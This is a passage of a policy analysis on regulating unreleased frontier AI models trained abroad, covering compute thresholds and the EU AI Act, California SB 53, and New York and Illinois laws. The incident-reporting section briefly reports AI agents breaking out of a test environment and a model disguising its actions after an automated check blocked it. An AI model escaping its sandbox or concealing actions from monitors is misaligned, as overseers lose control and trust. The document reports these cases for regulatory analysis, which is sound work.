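President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created a reporting duty that applied whether or not a model was released. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intention to develop them, had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests.

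Until Commerce wrote a more detailed definition, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and capacity. That maximum is equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at the peak speed in the Commission's example. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers.

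In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have worked in three steps:

1. A "covered U.S. person" would notify the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. Acquiring a cluster of the specified size would also count.
2. The bureau would send questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests.
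3. The company would have 30 days to answer.

The definition of a covered person included American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organised under American law, "including foreign branches". A Californian developer that trained a model through its Riyadh branch would therefore have had to report the run. The definition did not clearly cover a Saudi subsidiary, which is organised under Saudi law. The bureau might have argued that the American parent was conducting the run, especially if engineers in California directed it.

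Even at its strongest, this duty only required companies to inform the government, so a company could report a dangerous training run and go ahead with it. But the government would have learned of a private model before training began. Kwon and Casper describe a similar approach in medicine, where companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. No national law now in force appears to impose a comparable duty on companies that plan or conduct a large training run, regardless of what they intend to do with the model. The EU's notification duty applies only if the company plans to market the model. South Korea's safety duty applies only if there is an effect on Korean users or the Korean market, and the US federal bill that would cover steps towards a training run has not passed.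 The nearest equivalent is a state law, California's SB 53, whose definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training.

### Which company the duty could attach to

A compute threshold identifies a model, but to have authority over a training run in Riyadh, a government also needs a link to somebody involved in the run or to the place where it happens. The developer designs the model, the data-centre operator runs the building, and a cloud company may rent out the chips inside it. One company can fill all three roles. The table compares the links, using the American measures as examples where they fit.

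| Link | Californian developer | Host-state developer | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, as in the September 2024 proposal | Covered, including its foreign branches | Not covered | The developer trains through a foreign subsidiary |
| Cloud company, as in a proposal of January 2024 | Not covered, because the duty concerned foreign customers | Covered if it rents from an American provider | The developer owns its chips or rents them from a non-American company |
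| Owner or operator of the cluster, as in Executive Order 14110 | Covered if an American company holds the cluster | Covered if an American company holds the cluster | A foreign company holds the cluster |
| Territory, under a host-state or guest-country duty | Covered | Covered | Neither country has such a duty, or the treaty removes it |

The cloud proposal combined duties from two executive orders. American companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, a requirement from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report transactions that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The reports would have covered foreign developers that had no duties of their own to the United States. Commerce had not finalised this proposal either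 when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

An American duty on cloud providers could cover much of the world's capacity outside the United States, because American operators accounted for 48% of projects by value in the data-centre survey by Richardson and colleagues. But the Saudi hubs would weaken it, because the service provider in a Virtual Hub must be incorporated in Saudi Arabia, and an American cloud company would therefore have to use a Saudi subsidiary. A duty limited to American entities and their foreign branches would not clearly apply to that subsidiary, even if its chips, software and managers came from the parent.

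The EU has no similar duty. Meyers and colleagues write that the AI Act "barely contemplates" the cloud and model platforms that now host many models, although these platforms could be important for monitoring risk. They mainly discuss platforms as sales channels. A company that only rents out chips for a private training run fits the Act's categories of provider, deployer, importer and distributor even less well than those platforms do.

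The data centre operator knows how much power the building uses. The cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the training compute. However, it may not be able to tell training from ordinary use. Only the developer knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). A reporting duty on the developer would therefore produce the best information, while a duty on the cloud company would provide some check on a developer that didn't report.

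The host-state developer would escape both of these duties if it trained on its own chips in its own data centre. A foreign government might still have influence through its controls on chip exports. When the US Commerce Department approved advanced chip sales to the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it attached security and reporting conditions, and a licence could in principle require notice of any run above 10^26 operations. Without such a condition, the territorial link would be the only remaining basis for a reporting duty. The hub treaty could use that link by requiring every operator in the zone to report planned runs above a set size to both governments, but nothing in the published summaries of the Saudi draft suggests such a clause.

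### What belongs in the count

The formula C = 6ND estimates compute well for pre-training, when a model processes a fixed body of text. It is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the better attempts. This stage has grown, and at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart on which it used about as much compute as pre-training. A training run can therefore be below a threshold when pre-training ends and cross it during reinforcement learning, while staff are already using early versions.

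As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose the model writes the samples itself and they are equally long. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six. For each parameter and each token of sample length, writing 100 samples therefore takes about 200 operations and training on the ten kept samples takes about 60. The total of 260 is more than four times the compute for training on the ten samples alone.

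A provider can leave out the compute used for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, for evaluations, and for experiments that only informed its researchers. It can also exclude the training of separate reward models, which score the main model's answers. A company with a long research programme can therefore produce a capable model with a fairly small final training run, and most of the compute it used beforehand will not appear in the total.

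A distilled model can fall below the EU's compute threshold even when the model that wrote its training data is well above it. Suppose the developer in Case D uses its large model, which has 6 × 10^11 parameters and needed 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, to write 5 × 10^12 tokens of private training data for a new model with 2 × 10^10 parameters. Writing the data takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, and training the small model takes about 6 × 10^23. The total, 6.6 × 10^24, is below the threshold, but twice as much data would put the small model above it. If the developer instead made the small model by compressing the large one's weights, the Commission could treat the two as the same model, and this total would be irrelevant.

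A developer could also split the work to stay below a threshold, but the Commission's method makes this difficult because it adds up compute over the model's whole life, including the training behind any weights that the provider merges or starts from. Splitting the work between companies is easier, because in the Commission's view a second company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, a third is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the second company could add more than three times the systemic-risk threshold without becoming a provider. The American proposal of 2024 applied to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, so two runs of 6 × 10^25 on the same weights might each have fallen below the trigger, unless the bureau treated them as one.

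Training compute also excludes inference compute, the compute spent on running a model. Many current models give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, which takes more inference compute. A company that owns 100,000 chips can give its private model far more inference compute than most customers would pay for. The Code of Practice lists inference compute among its possible trigger points, but the EU's threshold does not count it.

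### Rising efficiency

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency rises threefold each year, the number of years before a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs only 10^25 is:

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1

A fixed compute threshold would miss a capability once developers could reach it with less compute than the threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If a capability needed a tenfold reduction to fall below the threshold, that would take about 2.2 years at the estimated rate, but the range allows anything from 1.4 to almost four years.

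*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on using a single rate. When the main innovations were tested separately in small models, they accounted for only a small part of the gain that earlier research had found. Most of the rest came from improvements that save more compute as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small developers may therefore have gained less than the threefold figure implies. The result covers 2012 to 2023 and largely leaves out the recent growth of reinforcement learning and distillation, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

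The estimates also rely on published training methods. A developer that keeps its models private may keep its methods private too, so an internal model could be more capable than outsiders would infer from its compute.

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their companies some of the burden. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the Code, supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the classification. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on press coverage of an internal note. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers'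 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. At the end of July, Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act still listed the threshold as 10^25.

A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models that happen to be large, but it would also miss more of the capable models that efficient training makes possible. To address this, the Act directs the Commission to adjust the thresholds and add other indicators when algorithms or hardware improve. Meyers and colleagues question whether training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, sign of risk. Their project's sponsors included Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, though the researchers say the sponsors are not responsible for its contents. DeepSeek's model is some evidence for the researchers'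 point. The company built R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, on it and reported results close to those of OpenAI's best public model at the time.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and decide what safety measures to require on other grounds. A crude filter is acceptable for this purpose as long as somebody checks the models it selects. The European Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but considers it the most suitable criterion at present because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

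Compute thresholds can also apply earlier to unreleased models than other measures can. A developer can estimate compute before it has a model whose capabilities can be tested or a product whose users or revenue can be counted. A threshold will still miss some dangerous models, particularly small ones built with the help of a larger one. But the larger model needed a big training run, and if a duty had applied to that run, a regulator would at least know where the small model's abilities came from.

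This defence works for a duty to notify, which places little burden on an honest developer if its model turns out to be harmless. It is much weaker for a duty to stop training or pay for elaborate safeguards. It also depends on a regulator somewhere having authority over the developer and following up the notice.

### Cases A to D

In Case A, the September 2024 proposal would have applied to the Californian company as soon as it planned to conduct the run within six months, even though the model was only put into storage. At present, a compute-based duty could apply to the stored model mainly through Article 52, and only if the company intended to sell the model in the EU when it planned the training. Article 52 treats the host-state company the same way, but the American proposal would not have covered it.

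Case B changes little for the private model itself, because using it to build a successor in the zone is not a plan to market it. If the successor is intended for sale in the EU, the developer must notify the Commission once it expects the successor's training compute to exceed 10^25 operations. That total might include compute used for some of the private model's work, such as writing private training data, but not the compute used to train the private model. If the Californian company has signed the Code of Practice, its framework should also take account of the private model that builds the successor.

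Case C depends on how the EU resolves the dispute about internal use. If giving staff in a Paris office access to the model counts as placing it on the market, a developer that planned this from the start would have had to notify the Commission before pre-training began, wherever the chips were. The same would apply to the host-state company. If it does not count, neither developer has to notify the Commission, although the model is more than ten times over the threshold and people in the EU use it every day.

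In Case D, the smaller model is on the Union market, so its developer must determine whether that model's own training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. As the distillation example shows, that total can depend on how much text the larger model generated for it. The larger model's 1.1 × 10^26 operations trigger no duties in the EU unless the Commission treats the two as one model, or treats using the larger model to make the product as placing the larger model on the market.

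## Duties placed on the developer

A compute threshold identifies the training runs that deserve a government's attention, but a law also has to specify who is responsible. California, New York and Illinois have placed duties on the developer. Whether a company is covered depends on the models it trains and the revenue it earns, and several of its duties apply to models it never releases. These laws are the best evidence against the claim that nobody regulates an unreleased model trained abroad, at least when the developer is Californian. They probably change nothing for a company based in the host country.

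### Who counts as a developer under SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has "initiated the training" of one and intends to use that much compute. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run, well before it passes the threshold. Planning a run is not enough under SB 53, whereas the proposed federal Risk Evaluation Act would also count some steps before training starts.

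Most of the duties that matter for an unreleased model fall only on large frontier developers. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

### Duties that do not wait for release

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" for its frontier models, and must then implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Three of them expressly concern models that nobody outside the company can use:

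- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased weights against theft and tampering;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the definition includes development and storage, it covers models that are still being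 trained and models that are stored but unused.

SB 53 holds each company to the commitments in its own framework but does not set a level of safety, so a company with a vague framework has little to breach. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, credits the law with making developers accountable for their own commitments but considers transparency alone insufficient.

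Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The word "any" could let a company evade this duty by making no assessment, since it would then have nothing to summarise. The company's framework should prevent that, because it must describe how the company assesses this risk.

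Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
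2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to fit into this list. Nobody was hurt, and the reported damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth category requires deception, and OpenAI's account mostly concerns agents that broke out of a test environment. OpenAI's long-running model comes closer to that category because it disguised its actions after an automated check blocked it, but a regulator would still have to connect this to catastrophic risk. Theft of an unreleased model's weights might be the most serious event in an offshore data centre, but it is not reportable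 in itself unless somebody is hurt.

The transparency report is the duty triggered by release. A frontier developer must publish the report before or when it "deploys" a new model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving access to an outside evaluator does not count, and a developer does not have to publish a report for a model that stays private. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments.

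Late amendments to the bill removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The public can therefore read a company's description of how it handles internal models in general, but not its conclusions about any particular model. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

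### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It also requires developers to have frameworks that address internal use and to periodically summarize the risks of that use.

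| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Periodic |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
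| Territorial limit | None in the statute | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None in LegiScan's summary, which may omit one |

The Illinois audit is the largest difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. The auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Since the framework has to address internal use, an audit could show whether the company treats its private models as it promised. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the company must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which could mean indefinitely if the weights are in permanent storage.

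The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than California's SB 53. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act also lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements by regulation, and SB 53 contains no comparably broad power. New York could therefore ask for more information about internal models without a new statute.

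### What remains of the RAISE Act offshore

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This limit applies to each model separately, so a developer can have an office in Manhattan and sell one model widely in New York without having any duties under the Act for a second model that it builds and uses elsewhere.

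A training run in Riyadh could still meet the condition. If engineers in New York design the model or write its training code, the company has arguably developed it partly in New York, even though the chips are elsewhere. The model may also be "operating" partly in New York if staff there send it requests and use its answers. Neither argument depends on the model being released. But to avoid the act, a company could keep one project away from its New York staff, which would cost it far less than leaving the New York market.

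The act covers developing and operating models in New York as well as making them available there, but lawyers' summaries can make it look even narrower than it is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which would exclude every private model. That summary should not reassure a company with researchers in the state.

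Government models are a separate exception. The RAISE Act's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a foreign ministry that trained a model in a Private Hub would not be a frontier developer, even if its contractors worked in New York.

### What connects California to a run in Riyadh

SB 53 has no territorial clause. Read literally, it covers a Saudi company that trains a large enough model, even if the company has never dealt with anyone in California. A court would be unlikely to read it that way, because California's courts presume that the legislature is regulating conduct within the state unless it indicates otherwise. A court also needs some connection between the defendant and California before it can hear the case.

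The Californian company supplies that connection because it has its headquarters in the state, and its staff there would normally write and publish the framework and send the summaries. California can enforce those duties without regulating anything in Saudi Arabia. The duty to comply with the framework is more open to legal challenge, because it could govern how the company secures weights or supervises agents inside the zone. Even so, the company made the promise in California and probably makes the important decisions there.

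The company might also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause. American courts infer this doctrine from Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce, and use it to strike down state laws that discriminate against outside commerce or burden it excessively. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the law's large effects there did not by themselves make it invalid.

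The pork case helps California only partly. That law regulated sales inside the state, whereas SB 53's duties for internal models do not depend on a sale anywhere. The Court also distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. This distinction helps California if it enforces SB 53 against a California company, but weakens its position if it pursues the host-state company. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial limit, which exempts some offshore runs, could help protect its act from such a challenge.

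A training run abroad raises a further problem because states have less freedom to pass laws that affect foreign relations. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. SB 53 also requires disclosures, and some of them could concern business abroad. No known agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia conflicts with it. But if a hub treaty gave a federal agency sole responsibility for AI in an American hub, the company could argue that the treaty overrides SB 53.

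### "Extensively", material changes and summaries

Kwon and Casper consider the California and New York laws the most explicit about internal use among those they studied, but they find three weaknesses. The first is that the laws do not define "extensively". The word might refer to how long staff use a model, how often they use it, how many internal systems depend on it, or how much the company relies on its answers. A model that ten researchers use to direct every training run could be indispensable to the company despite having so few users.

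They suggest replacing "extensively" with a functional test, such as whether the company relies on the system for consequential work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. A limit on cumulative inference compute would be easier to check but might not reflect the risk. Until a legislature or court defines the word, each company will decide what it means. The ambiguity affects only the item on reviewing assessments before use. The duties to describe how the company manages internal-use risk and to send periodic summaries apply without that qualifier.

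Kwon and Casper's second criticism is that companies decide which changes to a model matter. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily throughout February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company does not have to make an extra disclosure if it considers each step immaterial. The next quarterly summary then describes a model that is still changing. One assessed model can also branch into several versions that develop separately.

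This criticism needs some adjustment for a model that never leaves the company. The provision on "substantially modified" models determines when a developer owes a new transparency report, which is required only if the model is deployed. Summaries of internal-use risk are due on a schedule instead. For a private model, the discretion that concerns Kwon and Casper lies in the developer's choice of how often its framework requires a new assessment.

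Their third objection, the most serious for offshore runs, is that regulators receive summaries without test data, methods or incident logs, and neither statute provides an independent check on the summaries' accuracy. A false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The Illinois audits answer part of this objection, but finding that a company followed its framework does not necessarily show that the model is safe.

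### SB 53 after its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing laws like SB 53, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. SB 53 is also supposed to produce evidence for later laws, so that legislators neither act too early nor wait until the harm is done.

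The report leaves some basic choices open, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Kwon and Casper's account of verification fits the statute better, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive summaries and review incident reports but gives it no express power to inspect a model or demand the data behind a summary.

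Outsiders can read a published framework, but the summaries on internal use are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot tell whether the quarterly duty has changed how any company handles a private model. The state's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

Ziosi and her co-authors expect California to need a response to recursive self-improvement, the extreme form of the danger in Case B. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services itself, which is relevant to how much weight to give their support for the general approach.

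### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 uses compute to identify the models it covers and revenue to identify the companies that owe the main duties. In a 2025 Carnegie paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, in which the rules would apply mainly to companies. A government could decide which companies to cover using a measure such as their spending on AI research and development.

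Placing duties on the developer suits private models because the duties don't need a new triggering event each time a company builds one. Nobody has to decide when an experiment became a deployment, or whether the fifth version of an internal agent is a new model. Many of the relevant precautions also apply to the whole company. For example, OpenAI failed to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in for several days because of how its staff handled alerts, and testing one model before release would not have corrected that. An offshore developer also keeps its nationality when it moves its chips.

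Critics can reply that risk does not depend on company size. A small, well-funded laboratory may build a more dangerous model than a large company, and a spending test might capture a company whose research goes mostly into harmless products. California's legislators accepted part of this objection in SB 53's findings, acknowledging that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this could require more legislation.

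A company can also restructure to avoid company-based duties, but restructuring does not change how much compute a model needs. Inspectors at a regulated company also still have to choose which models to examine. Company-based duties and model-based tests therefore work better together, with the company responsible for security, supervision and reporting, and compute or capability tests identifying which models need closer attention.

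In a company-based rule, spending would be a better trigger than revenue for the developers considered here. A company that keeps its best model private gives up sales revenue but still pays for the chips. California could reconsider its trigger under SB 53, which requires the Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check.

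### Four ways to avoid the duties

**A subsidiary trains the model.** If the Californian company creates a Saudi subsidiary to conduct the run, the subsidiary is on paper a large frontier developer from the first day, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward its own. California would still have to establish authority over a Saudi company. It might do better to argue that the parent "initiated the training" if people in California designed the model and ordered the run. If the parent is already a large frontier developer because of other models, its framework and summaries must cover "its" frontier models, but it is unclear whether "its" includes a subsidiary's model. A joint venture that the Californian company does not control would be even harder to regulate.

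A developer that sells a model's weights is still its developer, because that status comes from having trained the model. If the buyer is independent of the developer and wants to use the model, the sale also counts as deployment and triggers a transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that, under New York's law, companies that only use, host or license someone else's model are not frontier developers. This leaves a gap, because a buyer could use the model extensively for its own research without owing an internal-use summary, as long as it did not train the model further in a way that made it a developer itself. New York requires a developer to renew its disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owner, so the office would learn of the sale if the act covered the model.

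If the owner is a holding company in the same group, the result depends on whether an affiliate counts as a "third party". SB 53 defines "affiliate" and "deploy" but leaves this unresolved.

A laboratory can raise billions from investors and still fall below the revenue floor for large frontier developers, particularly if it sells no access to its models. As a frontier developer, it would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to send summaries. The penalty provisions in both California and New York also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a civil penalty under those provisions. Both states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so even a fast-growing company has some delay before the rules for large developers apply.

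**The developer belongs to the host state.** The $500 million revenue floor may not exempt this developer. The definition counts revenue earned anywhere, including by affiliates, so if a sovereign wealth fund controls the developer, the income of the fund's other companies could put it far above the floor. The developer is protected more by having no staff, assets or business in California, which leaves California almost no basis for a case.

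SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal government entity. If a federal agency commissioned a secret model and the contract forbade disclosure, California probably could not require a summary. The exception would cover only the conflicting duty.

### Proposals in Washington

Congress has power over foreign commerce and can regulate American companies abroad, so a federal duty would avoid most of the constitutional doubts about a state law. Congress could also replace the state laws with weaker ones.

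The most relevant proposals come from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would require large developers to tell the federal government confidentially, every quarter and after any material change, how far they had automated their own AI research. Developers would also undergo government examinations and audits. If those measures failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to halt a system's development or internal deployment. No American law now in force expressly provides for that.

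In October the group presented a further framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This duty would address Case B directly because it would begin with the use that makes the private model important. The framework remains an advocacy group's proposal, but its timing is favourable because a federal task force under Jay Clayton is working out how the government should deal with AI developers.

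Toh's call for safeguards on private uses, in an October brief for the Brennan Center, has the same status. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a Senate measure announced in September would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The measure's value here would depend on whether those requirements cover models that the companies never offer to consumers.

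In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which has no legal effect and lets sponsors collect comments before they introduce a bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls it the most serious AI safety bill so far. The 269-page draft includes a transparency framework similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It would reportedly also bar state AI laws for three years.

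Such a bar would matter more for private models than for released ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress adopted only SB 53's release provisions and blocked the rest, the Californian company would lose its clearest duties in Cases A and B. If it instead kept the internal-use provisions and applied them to American companies wherever they train, the law would cover the offshore run more securely than it does now.

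The White House has also pressed to pre-empt state AI laws. President Trump issued an executive order against them in December 2025, and his administration published a national policy framework in March 2026. Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and an opponent of the plan, argues in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026) that the framework would in effect stop states from regulating the development of models before deployment. Neither document can repeal a state statute without Congress. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors were still treating SB 53 as a working law that federal policymakers could learn from.

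### Cases A to D

For the Californian company, the two laws with known territorial wording apply to the larger model as follows.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A: stored | The framework covers the model, including the security of its weights. Incidents are reportable. | Only if the company developed it partly in New York |
| B: builds its successor in the zone | As in A, with a review before extensive use and regular risk summaries | Only if the company developed or operates it partly in New York |
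| C: used by EU staff | As in B | As in B |
| D: used to train a smaller model sold in the EU | As in B | As in B |

In Case A the company has no internal use to summarise, but its framework must still cover unreleased weights wherever they are. The company would break California law if it promised strong protection and then left the weights poorly guarded in Riyadh. If the Illinois act has no territorial limit of its own, an auditor could also examine that promise from 2028.

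SB 53 adds the most in Case B because the EU's duties for models barely apply there. A company that relies on a model every day to build the next one could hardly deny that it uses the model extensively. It must first follow its own review procedure and then regularly report the risks to California. But the law does not forbid the work, and the state may not learn of a problem until months after the company does.

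In Case C, whether the company must publish a transparency report depends on who employs the staff in its European office. If they work for the Californian company itself, they are internal users and no report is due. If they work for a subsidiary, California could argue that the subsidiary is a third party and that the company has deployed the model. The company would answer that nobody outside the group has access.

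In Case D, using the larger model to write training data for a commercial product is still internal use, so the framework and the summaries apply. The smaller model needs its own transparency report only if it also exceeds 10^26 operations, and a distilled model may fall far below that threshold. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, but MultiState notes that the final version left them out.

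California, New York and Illinois could not realistically enforce any duty against the host-state company in any of the four cases. Its European office in Case C and its European customers in Case D connect it to the EU, but not to these three states. Renting servers from an American company would not change this, since the duties fall on whoever trains the model. Opening a research office in San Francisco might, if the people there helped to start the training run.

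## How a regulator could learn of an unreleased run abroad and enforce against it

A duty that covers private models has little effect if the regulator never learns that a model exists. Regulators normally establish jurisdiction over an activity, demand information, check compliance and then enforce. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal models. The regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but it cannot demand that information until it has jurisdiction. Customers who complain, researchers who run tests and competitors who look for weaknesses help the regulator oversee a released model, but they cannot examine one that its developer keeps private.

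How much a regulator knows about unreleased models depends on the company. California knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, so it lacks only the details of particular models. A foreign regulator may not know that a host-state company with no sales abroad is a developer. An offshore zone makes oversight harder, because the guest country's inspectors work in another country and the host state has agreed to leave most matters to them.

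### Registration and employees

New York's RAISE Act deals with part of the problem by requiring large frontier developers to identify themselves in a disclosure statement, which they file with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. California has no such register. As Kwon and Casper point out, New York will learn who the developers are, but not which internal systems they run or how capable those systems are.

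Most companies on the register will be ones New York could have identified without it. A host-state company with no staff in New York has no reason to file. The register would be more useful if the office used its power to consider further reporting rules and asked developers to list their internal models, including any they design partly in New York and train abroad.

Employees know much more than a register would contain. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Kwon and Casper report that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give monthly updates on the resulting investigation. They found no equivalent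 protections in the RAISE Act.

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes a safety researcher, but perhaps not the engineer who ordered the chips or the technician who maintains them in Riyadh. Either might know about a run that the safety team does not. A right to sue under Californian law is also of little use to someone who works for a Saudi company. Kwon and Casper add that whistleblowers must recognise the problem, understand its legal significance and risk their careers despite the protections. They still think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

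### Incident reports and subpoenas

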